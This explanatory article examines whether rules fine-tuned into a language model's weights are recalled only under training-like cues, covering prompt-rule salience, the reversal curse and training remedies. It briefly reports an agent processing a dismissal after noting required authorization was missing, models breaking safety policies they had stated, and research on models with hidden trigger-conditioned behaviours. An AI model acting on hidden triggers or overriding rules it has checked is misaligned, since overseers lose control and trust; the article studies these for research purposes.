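# Do Rules Stored in a Language Model's Weights Come to Mind Only When the Input Resembles Training?

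## What changes when a rule is in the weights and not in the prompt?

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and starts again. This is next-token prediction. Each step depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stays the same from one conversation to the next. In symbols, the model computes

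$$p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The prompt is the text that the developer and the user supply before the model begins to write. It forms the first part of $x$ and lasts for one conversation. Only training changes $\theta$.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning then continues with much less material, chosen for a purpose, such as sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. Some fine-tuning instead uses ratings to adjust the weights towards answers that people prefer. Much of a model's readiness to follow instructions comes from fine-tuning. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a study of how many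 instructions a model can handle at once, describes an early demonstration in which people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but no such tuning.

A developer can therefore put a rule in one of two places. Suppose a shop's support assistant should offer store credit when a user asks for a refund after 30 days. The developer can write this policy in the prompt, which changes the input $x$ and makes the policy an in-context rule, with its text present whenever the model answers. Or the developer can fine-tune the model, which changes the weights $\theta$, until it follows the policy without that text in the input. The policy is then an internalized rule.

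### The refund rule as a line in a long prompt

A rule in the prompt is easy to add and easy to undo. If the shop changes its refund window to 60 days, someone edits one line. But a real support prompt also covers tone, shipping, privacy, forbidden topics and the format of order numbers, and the conversation comes after it. The refund rule competes with all this other text to influence the next token. An item's salience is how strongly it draws attention compared with everything else in the input, and a rule can be present word for word and still have too little salience to affect the output.

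*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five models obey rules as the number of rules grows. Each model wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 simultaneous rules. The same five rules always applied, including a word-count range, a compulsory first word and a ban on exclamation marks; the rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of its rules in 94% of essays at 10 rules, 75% at 20, 24% at 40 and none at 80. At 80 rules, the other four models did so in at most 2% of essays.

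These figures count an essay as a failure if it breaks even one rule. A model that obeyed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, would therefore produce a perfect essay in fewer than 2% of attempts. In practice, slips are not independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that a model given eight constraints at once passed about 41% of them individually and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of cases. That is far more than the rate expected from independent failures, so failures cluster in some answers. Scoring each rule separately is less strict, but these scores also fall as rules are added. Kutomanov cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions to include given words, and when there were many instructions, most errors were omissions.

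A second reason not to apply Eliav's numbers directly to the shop is that every rule in that experiment applied to every essay. In a support prompt with 80 lines, perhaps three bear on any one message, so the model mainly has to find those three. The evidence on finding relevant rules is more direct. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions over a dialogue of up to 20 turns while requirements on the form of the answers accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22 percentage points on average. The repetition made no requirement easier to satisfy but put the text where the model was more likely to use it, which is good evidence that much of the earlier failure happened because the requirements weren't salient.

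It is less clear whether a rule's position matters in every setting. Kutomanov reports studies in which models used material at the beginning or end of a long input better than material in the middle, and others in which some models favoured early items in a list and some favoured late ones. Eliav moved the whole block of rules between the developer's part of the prompt and the user's. With 160 rules, this helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites earlier work on the instruction files that programmers give to coding agents, in which neither the length of the file nor the position of a policy within it changed how often agents complied. So a developer who writes the refund rule into a long prompt cannot count on any particular position to make the model follow it.

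### The refund rule as something learned

Training the rule into the weights avoids these difficulties. The prompt gets shorter, which saves computation in every conversation. The rule has no position in the input, so it cannot be badly placed. It also stays in the model when somebody else writes the prompt or there is no prompt, which matters most to companies whose models run inside thousands of other people's products.

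Large developers train their models to follow whole documents, called specifications, that describe how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic released an updated version alongside its model Claude Opus 4.5, describing the character traits, values and behaviour that the company wants. The textbook adds that outsiders have little idea how much effort any developer puts into making its model follow its specification, and that a mediocre specification may shape a model more than an excellent one if the developer works harder to make the model follow it.

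Suppose the developer trains the refund rule into the model by fine-tuning on a few hundred conversations in which a customer writes something like "I'd like a refund on an order I placed 45 days ago" and the assistant offers store credit. Every training step raises the probability of the tokens for "store credit" after text of that kind. Then a customer writes in June, "The boots I got at Easter have been nothing but trouble and I want my money back." The message contains neither "refund" nor a number of days, and no training example paired a message like this with store credit. Models do generalize, so some of what the model learned will carry over, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee how much.

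When the rule is in the prompt, the model can read it alongside the boots message, but when the rule is only in the weights, the model has to recall it with the help of the message and any reasoning it has written so far. A cue is anything in the input or that reasoning that triggers recall. Cue dependence is the degree to which the model recalls stored content only when the cue resembles the conditions under which it learned that content.

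### Cues in human memory

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. Textbooks such as Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* divide remembering into encoding (the initial learning), storage and retrieval, and explain that good encoding does not guarantee later recall. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone gave people lists of up to 48 words from named categories, then tested their recall with or without the category names. The names improved recall, especially for longer lists. They concluded that many of the words people had failed to recall were still in memory ("available") but could not be retrieved at the time (not "accessible").

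Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson went further in 1973 with a four-phase experiment, which Hannon and Craik (2001) describe in *Encoding specificity revisited*. People first studied pairs of weakly related words, such as whisky and WATER. They were told to learn the capitalized word and that its partner might help later. They then saw a new word strongly linked to a different sense of the target, such as lake, and wrote down six words it suggested. Many wrote "water". Next they circled any words on their own lists that they remembered from the study phase. Finally, they saw the original partners again (whisky and a blank) and tried to supply the missing words.

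In the third phase, people recognized only 24% of the studied words that they had just written down themselves. In the fourth, they recalled 63% of the targets when given the original partners. Because the recall test came later, it shows that many of the words were already in memory when people failed to recognize them. Tulving and Thomson drew the encoding specificity principle from this result. It says that how a person takes something in determines what gets stored, and "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". For example, if someone learned WATER as a drink, whisky would be an effective cue for it and lake would not.

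The effect is real but not uniform. In *Recallable but not recognizable*, Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) had students study single words and then produce them, either freely or when cued with strong associates. Students were asked immediately whether they had studied each word they produced. They wrongly rejected 22% of the studied words in the cued group and 7% in the uncued group. Hannon and Craik varied how closely a word's meaning at study matched its meaning at test. Recognition was around 50% in both matched conditions and 32% in one mismatched condition, as the principle predicts, but in the other mismatched condition it was as high as in a matched one.

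Only a hypothesis and a method carry over from these experiments to the shop's assistant. The hypothesis is that some cues may retrieve stored content when others don't. The method is to change the cue while holding the learning fixed, then see what is retrieved. The experiments tested people's memory for particular episodes, such as a list seen minutes before, and a language model's weights hold no obvious equivalent. We also shouldn't expect models to recall better than they recognize.

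### From stored rule to behaviour

For an internalized rule to govern what the assistant does, four steps must succeed. The first is encoding, in which training puts the rule into the weights. A developer can check this by testing the model in a context like the one it learned from, for example with another order placed 45 days ago. The second is recall. The boots message doesn't contain the policy, so the model must retrieve it, either explicitly in its reasoning or as an influence on the answer. The third is applicability judgement, deciding that this case falls under this rule. The model must recognize that "money back" is a refund request and that Easter is more than 30 days before June. The last is compliance. The model must offer store credit even if the customer pleads or threatens a bad review.

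Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the chance that the rule governs the answer is a product:

$$P(\text{encoded}) \times P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{encoded}) \times P(\text{judged to apply} \mid \text{recalled}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{judged to apply})$$

If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, the rule works about two times in three. A right answer doesn't prove that all four succeeded, since store credit is a common shop policy and a model might suggest it without recalling the rule. When the answer is wrong, we still can't tell which step failed. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) offers one way to separate the steps. It first has models state their own safety policies, then observes how they respond to requests under a prompt that contains no rules. A model that states a policy and then breaks it has encoded the policy in some form, so a later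 step failed.

A rule in the prompt doesn't have to be encoded in the weights or recalled from them, but it must be salient enough for the model to use. The model must still judge how the rule applies and then comply with it, and both steps cause many failures. In *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026), agents worked in simulated companies under handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and the best of 30 configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Some failures came from lost details, but others came after the agent had found the right passage. In one case, the handbook let only two named people authorize a dismissal. GPT-5.5 searched for their authorization, noted that there was none, and processed the dismissal anyway, which is a failure of compliance. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 had to check that a manager had approved a large expense, and it misjudged the case. It mistook the junior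 analyst who had posted the approval for the company's financial controller and cleared the item.

If the last two steps go equally well whether the rule is in the weights or in the prompt, training the rule in works better exactly when encoding and recall together are more reliable than salience. That assumption favors training, because a model with the text in front of it can check whether the limit was 30 days or 60, while a model working from its weights may recall the rule but get the number wrong.

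Developers can check encoding fairly easily, and they can raise it by training for longer. Recall is harder to check, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a customer might describe a late refund. One well-known reason for concern is the reversal curse, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot supply A when given B. But that result, like most research on what models can retrieve from their weights, concerns facts. Rules may be easier or harder to recall, since the natural cue for a rule is a situation and not a question. It remains unclear how closely a situation must resemble the training material before a model recalls the rule, and whether moving a rule from the prompt into the weights removes the salience problem or replaces it with a recall problem.

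## What is the reversal curse, and does it affect rules as well as facts?

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, September 2023) introduced the term and measured the effect in three experiments, two on facts about people and one on instructions. Its opening example is a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". Such a model may be able to answer the direct question "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?", which follows the order of the training sentence. It will often fail the reverse question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", which runs against that order.

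A customer's message to the shop's assistant works like one of these questions, since it gives the situation and the model has to produce the action. It is a direct question if the training text put the situation before the action in the refund rule, and a reverse question otherwise. The developer may never have thought about this order.

### Facts about invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, then paired them at random to make sure the facts were new to any model. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description. For another 30, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts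 can be reversed. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the facts that had appeared in only one order, using wordings that were not in the training text.

When the description had come first in training, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. When the questions reversed the training order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

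A score of zero could hide a weak effect, since a model might lean towards the right name without leaning far enough to write it. The researchers therefore compared the probability that the model gave to the correct name, after reading the description, with the probability it gave to a random name from the same dataset. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons:

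$$p_\theta(\text{correct name} \mid \text{description}) \approx p_\theta(\text{random name} \mid \text{description})$$

They also tried to remove the effect by varying the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama models, enlarging the dataset from 3,600 documents to 40,000 and using a different fine-tuning method. None of these changes helped, and neither did the 30 facts given in both orders.

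The model answered direct questions well, so we know it had encoded the facts. The problem was recall, and it went away when the fact was in the input. Berglund and colleagues put each statement in the prompt, with three worked examples of the task, and asked GPT-3 to reverse it. GPT-3 got every reversal right in all but one condition, where its smallest version, with 350 million weights, scored 97%.

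Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found the same contrast in a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning on the invented celebrities, it scored near zero on reverse questions, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it scored close to 100%. For their largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the model did worse as the input grew longer.

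### Facts about real people

Fine-tuning on a few thousand invented sentences differs greatly from ordinary pretraining, so Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in knowledge that a model already had. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of child and parent. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for the child. GPT-4 named the child at least once in ten tries for 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name.

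The researchers call this evidence tentative. They did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, so they could only suppose that sentences with the parent's name first were rarer there. A slightly different prompt might have raised the score. OpenAI might also have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals, so it may have declined some questions it could answer. They therefore tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and these too were much better at naming the parent than the child. The two percentages also cover different sets of questions, because the researchers asked GPT-4 the reverse question only about pairs it had already got right in the direct order. The 33% should therefore be compared with 100%.

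*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports a similar effect in ordinary pretrained models, based on estimates of how much a given training text raises the probability of a given output. In models of up to 52 billion weights, texts that contained the two halves of a statement in the same order as the test had consistently high influence, and texts with the halves flipped had much less. For pairs of English and Mandarin sentences, flipping the order cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. The estimates rest on a chain of approximations, but they agree with the fine-tuning results.

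### Instructions in two word orders

Berglund and colleagues came much closer to testing rules in their remaining experiment, which used instructions instead of facts. They wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned each pair into an instruction. One dataset used the wording "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". A person who had read either version would know how to answer the question.

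For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, to show what following the instruction looks like. The other 100 pairs appeared only as instructions. The researchers trained Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights on one dataset or the other, with 20 passes through the data, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then asked each model the 100 held-out questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the prescribed one exactly.

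All three model sizes scored above 80% when the question had come first in the instruction and below 7% when the answer had come first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few correct answers in the second case to chance. The answers are related in meaning to the questions, so a model that picks a plausible answer from among those it has seen will sometimes be right. Longer training did not help, and accuracy kept fluctuating between 0% and 7%.

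The demonstrations rule out that the models failed because they had never learned to act on such sentences. Each dataset included demonstrations for 1,000 of its pairs, and the models trained on question-first instructions carried out the 100 instructions they had never seen demonstrated. The models trained on answer-first instructions also saw demonstrations for 1,000 pairs but could not do the same.

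The success is harder to interpret because "Answer [question] with [answer]" puts the answer just after the question, as the test does. A model that had only learned to continue the question with the answer would score as well as one that had learned the sentence as an instruction. So the experiment is strong evidence that one wording fails in these models, but weaker evidence that the other works because the models learned a rule.

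### The refund rule in both wordings

The shop's rule can be written condition first ("If a customer asks for a refund after 30 days, offer store credit") or action first ("Offer store credit when a customer asks for a refund after 30 days"). Suppose the developer fine-tunes one copy of the model on documents that contain only the condition-first sentence and another on documents that contain only the action-first sentence. Neither copy sees sample conversations about late refunds. A customer then writes, "I'd like a refund on an order I placed 45 days ago."

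If the instruction result carries over, the condition-first copy will usually offer store credit, because the message resembles the half of the rule that came first. The action-first copy will offer it no more often than a model that never saw the rule, though it may still guess right sometimes.

Now suppose the developer instead asks both copies, "When do you offer store credit?" The action-first copy should recite the policy correctly, while the condition-first copy may struggle. This test would lead the developer to approve the action-first copy, which fails with customers, and worry about the condition-first copy, which works.

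Reversing a rule takes more care than reversing a fact about identity. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a statement that follows from it. The condition-first and action-first sentences mean the same thing, so a model that has learned one ought to behave as if it had learned the other. But the rule doesn't imply that every customer who receives store credit asked for a refund late, because the shop may also offer credit for a damaged gift. A fair reverse test would therefore be to ask the model for one situation in which the assistant offers store credit. The answer "only after late refund requests" would go beyond what the model had learned.

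The difference between the two wordings matters most when the developer teaches the rule through documents. In a sample conversation, the customer's message always comes before the assistant's reply, so training on conversations puts the condition first. A specification, or an article about one, can use either wording, and some kinds of rule tend to be written action first, as in "Do not discuss an order until the customer has confirmed their email address."

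Berglund and colleagues note that useful information is likely to appear many times in a large training set, and in different orders, which may mask the curse. By the same reasoning, the rule most at risk would be an obscure one that the documents mention once or twice. A developer could write every rule in both orders, since training on both orders largely removes reversal failures, at least for the facts in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). The developer would have to do this for each rule separately, because in the experiment on invented people, seeing 30 facts in both orders did not help the models reverse the others.

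### Naming the condition of a learned behaviour

Researchers have also studied models that behave differently when a particular condition holds. Asking such a model to name the condition is like asking "When do you offer store credit?" The model has learned to go from the condition to the behaviour, and answering requires the reverse, so the reversal curse predicts that it will fail.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights that had each learned a conditional behaviour from examples. They described the behaviour to the model, asked what triggered it, and scored the overlap between its guess and the true condition from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0. The researchers then added reversed examples to the training, in which the model read a response and had to produce the request that had led to it. The scores rose to only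 0.02 and 0.04, even when just the best of 200 guesses counted.

Earlier work had found that reversed examples do help larger models, including GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Shen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because small models lack the reasoning ability the task needs, or because the earlier work used simpler behaviours. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed both the size of the model and the kind of behaviour. They got much better results by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded guesses that brought out the behaviour when tested. The reward gave the models feedback on how close their guesses were, so the improvement may come as much from search as from recall.

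A model can also follow a rule without being able to state it even when the rule has no hidden condition. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. The training recipes replaced these ingredients but never mentioned a rule. On 100 new dishes, the share of answers without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal also asked the model to list what it would use for each dish, and then what a traditional chef would add that it would avoid. The model named 0.48 of the five banned ingredients on average before training and 0.16 after. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients left the score at 0.16.

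Reversal is probably not the main cause here. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the share of answers that included at least one banned ingredient fell from 93% to 36%. The model had apparently learned to avoid the words in nearly any talk of cooking, which would also make it hard for the model to list them when asked what was banned. The practical lesson is still similar to the one from the refund example. The models in the earlier study stated a safety policy correctly and then broke it, whereas Agarwal's model followed a rule that it could hardly state.

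### Recognition where recall fails

Berglund and colleagues described the curse as a failure to generalize from what the model has learned. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, argue that the model has often learned the connection but cannot recall it in reverse. They fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights on the invented celebrities, then asked about each person with an open question, which required the model to produce the answer, and a multiple-choice question with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. They scored each open answer by how many words of the correct answer it contained. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

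| Order in training | Open question: name given, description wanted | Open question: description given, name wanted | Multiple choice, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 92–97% | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 5–11% | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The reversal curse appears on the open questions. Models trained with the name first could almost never recall a name from its description, but they could usually recognize the right name among four options. This multiple-choice result is the main evidence for Lin and colleagues' interpretation.

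Description-first training gave stranger results. These models could produce the right name from a description about nine times in ten, yet they did no better than guessing when they had to pick the same name from four options. The name and the description appeared together in both kinds of training text, but only one kind helped models pass multiple-choice tests, which also counts against the idea that they pass simply because the two appeared together.

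Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to models starting recall from a person's name. They told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, and in 70% to 100% of cases the fact began with a name, even when the question had supplied only a description. One model had been trained on a sentence that described the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" before giving the name. Given the description and four names, it wrote that a different person on the list had composed the work, and chose that person. If models start from the names in the options, they have to recall what each of the four people did, which they can do only if their training text went from name to description. Several changes to the training barely weakened the habit.

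It is unclear how this applies to rules, which have no names to start from. If the input mentioned store credit, or the model listed it as a possible reply while reasoning, a rule that states its action first might become easier to recall, because the cue would match its first half. That would help only if the model works from possible actions back to their conditions. Lin and colleagues studied facts about people and, in a smaller test, books and their stories, but not rules, so which half of a rule a model starts from is still an open question.

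### How far the instruction result reaches

The experiment on instructions is the best direct evidence that the reversal curse affects rules, but it differs from real rules in ways that could make it overstate or understate the effect. Its pairs were arbitrary, so nothing about the question makes "Charlotte's Web" the right answer. A refund policy has reasons behind it and resembles the policies of thousands of other shops, which could give a model other ways to arrive at the right action. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with facts. When they fine-tuned Gemini on related statements about 110 invented categories, it got some reversals right, at a rate above chance. They suggest that other statements in the training text supported the reversed conclusion. The model still did substantially better with the statements in its prompt.

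The experiment's conditions were also unrealistically easy to match. Each instruction named one exact question, and the test repeated it word for word, so the model never had to decide whether a case fell under the instruction, as it would with the message about the boots bought at Easter. A condition-first refund rule could therefore do much worse than the experiment's score of over 80% when customers phrase things in their own way.

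Under exact matching, a model that had moved towards the right answer without producing it would score zero. For the invented celebrities, the researchers checked the probabilities and found no such movement, but for the instructions they report only exact matches. The two wordings also differ in more than order, since only one contains the phrase "when you see". Order is the most likely cause because the results match those on facts, but the experiment does not isolate it.

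The models date from early 2023, had at most 30 billion weights and answered without reasoning first. Lampinen and colleagues' results show that the curse for facts persisted in a later model, but they don't establish how large the gap is in 2026 models. For rules, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the instruction experiment on a newer model. Berglund and colleagues listed logical implications, such as "X implies Y", among the relations that still needed testing.

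The closest later work tests procedures without varying which half of a rule comes first. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary test on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. The test required new combinations of steps, and the model again did better with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on the text of instructions, mostly short computer programs, and then tested whether the models could carry them out without seeing them. This too was less reliable than putting the instruction in the prompt. Their training text always described the task before giving the instruction, which is the favourable order, so they did not test the reverse. A direct test would train a current model on a few dozen realistic policies, half worded condition first and half action first, and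 then send it messages from customers who never use the policies' own words.

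## Why does learning one direction leave the other unlearned?

Training on "A is B" teaches a model what should follow A, but not what should follow B. This partly explains the reversal curse, but models also learn many things that no training sentence states. A model that has seen thousands of relations in both directions could in principle infer the reverse of a new one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, showed why ordinary training does little to teach this. They used a model small enough that we can follow a training step by hand.

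### One training step, worked by hand

In this model every token is a fixed list of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and the weights form a single $d \times d$ matrix $M$. The model reads one token, $x$, and gives each possible next token $y$ the score $x^\top M y$. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{x^\top M y}}{\sum_v e^{x^\top M v}}$$

Suppose the training text contains token $a$ followed by token $b$. Training reduces the loss $-\log p(b \mid a)$, and one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

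$$\Delta M = \eta \, a \, (b - \bar v)^\top, \qquad \bar v = \sum_v p(v \mid a)\, v$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of all embeddings, weighted by the model's current predictions. The step adds what the model should have predicted after $a$ and subtracts what it did predict. The effect on the score of any token $y$ after any input $x$ is then

$$\Delta \,\text{score}(y \mid x) = \eta \, (x \cdot a)\, \big((b - \bar v) \cdot y\big)$$

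The factor $x \cdot a$ measures how much the input $x$ resembles the training input $a$. On the direct question the input is $a$ itself, so the factor is about 1 and the score for $b$ rises. On the reverse question the input is $b$, so the factor is $b \cdot a$. If the two embeddings are orthogonal, the factor is zero and none of the scores change.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with "late" standing for a late refund request, "credit" for an offer of store credit and "delivery" for something unrelated. Their embeddings are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The weights start at zero, so the model gives every next token a probability of one third. One step on "late, credit" with $\eta = 3$ produces

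$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where rows are inputs and columns are outputs. The probability of "credit" after "late" jumps from 33% to 91%. The row for "credit" still holds only zeros, so the probability of "late" after "credit" remains 33%, a pure guess.

Real embeddings overlap a little. If we change the embedding of "credit" to $(0.1, 0.995, 0)$, its overlap with "late" is 0.1, and the same step raises the probability of "credit" after "late" to 89%. The probability of "late" after "credit" falls slightly, from 33% to 30%. The step trained the model to produce "credit" after any word whose embedding is similar to that of "late". Since the embedding of "credit" is now slightly similar, the model becomes more likely to repeat "credit". A small overlap therefore doesn't make the model learn the reverse fact.

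Zhu and colleagues proved a general version under several assumptions. The embeddings are random and stay fixed, so the overlap between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 with 1,000 dimensions. Sequences are two tokens long, and training takes very small steps on the ordinary next-token loss. The weights start out small and random, or come from a pretrained model that gives each new pair roughly the probability of a guess. The training set contains every pair in both orders except one, which appears only as $(x_1, y_1)$. If $d$ is large enough, then with high probability

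$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \ge \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

at every time $t$, where $L$ is the training loss, $L_{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on the missing order and $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the training loss could fall a thousandfold while the reversal loss stayed above 93% of its starting value. The pairs seen in both orders don't help with the odd one out, because in this model each lesson acts almost only on its own input. That fits the finding of Berglund and colleagues that 30 facts in both orders did not help a model to reverse the others.

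A loss function that treated both orders alike would remove the asymmetry, but it would also teach the model to write nonsense. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a model trained this way on "John is tall" would learn to write "tall is John".

Zhu and colleagues extended their result from two-token sequences to three-token statements, made of an entity, a relation and another entity, in a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above one divided by the size of the vocabulary. They then trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. It learned the training statements almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the missing orders. The weights from the first entity to the second had grown large,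 while those from the second to the first had stayed near zero. The entities here were single tokens, and the proofs cover only the two small models.

### A rival account: two representations of one entity

The proofs hold the embeddings fixed or start from special conditions, but real training doesn't have to. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that standard transformers can learn to reverse facts if each entity has a single vector of its own that training can adjust. They trained models with 1 to 18 layers to predict the second entity in a fact from the first entity and the relation. The training data included both directions of the facts about one set of entities, but only one direction of each fact about another set. On the missing directions, the models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position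 of the correct answer in the model's ranking, so a score of 1 means the correct answer always ranked first.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, so that the model had to read and write names. Reversal accuracy fell to 0.0% at every depth they tried. Because both versions trained the model to predict what comes next, that objective cannot be the whole explanation.

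This seems to conflict with the 24-layer experiment, in which single-token entities did not help. But Wang and Sun worked at a much larger scale, with between 2,500 and 100,000 entities in the set that taught reversal and three million training steps. Perhaps a model finds the reversible solution only after training on many more reversible pairs for much longer, but this is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too.

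Wang and Sun trace the failure with names to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the difficulty of joining scattered information into one concept. One of the two causes they propose is inconsistency. A transformer uses its lower layers to represent an entity it reads and its upper layers to represent an entity it is about to name, and the two representations need not match. What the model learns about Tom Smith when his name comes first may therefore not connect to Tom Smith as a possible answer.

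The other cause is entanglement. If two entities $u$ and $w$ have similar names, the names activate some of the same neurons, and a lesson about one disturbs the other. For one layer, the change in the representation of $u$ after a training step is

$$\Delta u = -\eta \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the patterns of neuron activity that the two names produce. The first term is the lesson about $u$. The second is a lesson about $w$ that spills over in proportion to the overlap.

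To test the idea, they built a model on Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, in which a network predicts an internal representation instead of the raw input. A recognition module turns each name into a vector, and a semantic module uses the vectors for the subject and the relation to predict the vector for the object. Training moves this prediction closer to the recognition module's vector for the correct object and further from the vectors of other entities in the same batch. An entity therefore has the same vector whether the model reads it or predicts it.

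This model reversed facts with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.864 when each module had one layer. The score dropped to 0.230 with three recognition layers and 18 semantic layers. The entanglement account predicts this drop because disturbances build up with depth. Replacing the recognition module with a memory layer that keeps different names apart improved the results greatly. The same layer did not help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that inconsistency has to be removed before the layer can work.

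Reversal also gave the model a new skill. After learning the values of X and Y, and that X plus Y equals Z, it could store the value of Z and use it in further deductions. On puzzles with about 400 to 6,500 facts, a version with the facts stored in its weights beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 reasoning models that were given the facts in their prompts. This is a rare case of stored knowledge outperforming text in the input, though Wang and Sun had trained their model specifically on this kind of deduction.

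The design's builders had to know in advance where in the network the concepts would appear, and the memory layer assumes that every name belongs to exactly one concept, so synonyms would cause trouble. In the hand-worked example, the two directions stay separate because the model has no way to share anything between them. The experiment shows that a network can share a great deal between them if it learns one representation for both roles, but standard language models trained on names don't seem to learn one.

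### Cures that change the training text

The most direct fix is to train the model on every document twice, once as written and once in reverse, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Reversing the text word by word would scramble names, so their better versions keep some chunks intact. A sentence that names Tom Cruise first and his mother last then also appears with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" at the start and "Cruise" at the end. The model still predicts one token at a time from left to right, as if the reversed text were a second language.

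On an artificial task with invented code names, models scored 0% on reversals after standard training and 100% after training with word reversal that kept names intact. Plain word reversal reached 96% when names had two words but 2% when they had five. Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights on the invented celebrities from the original experiments, cutting the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the chunks. Accuracy at naming the person from the description rose from 0% to 99% when training had put the name first, and accuracy at giving the description from the name rose from 4% to 70% when training had put the description first.

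Training in both directions also helped in pretraining, but the gains were smaller. A model with 1.4 billion weights was trained in both directions on half as much text as a model trained on ordinary text, so that both used the same amount of computation. Given a parent's name, the first model named the celebrity child within ten tries for 10% of questions, compared with 4% for the second.

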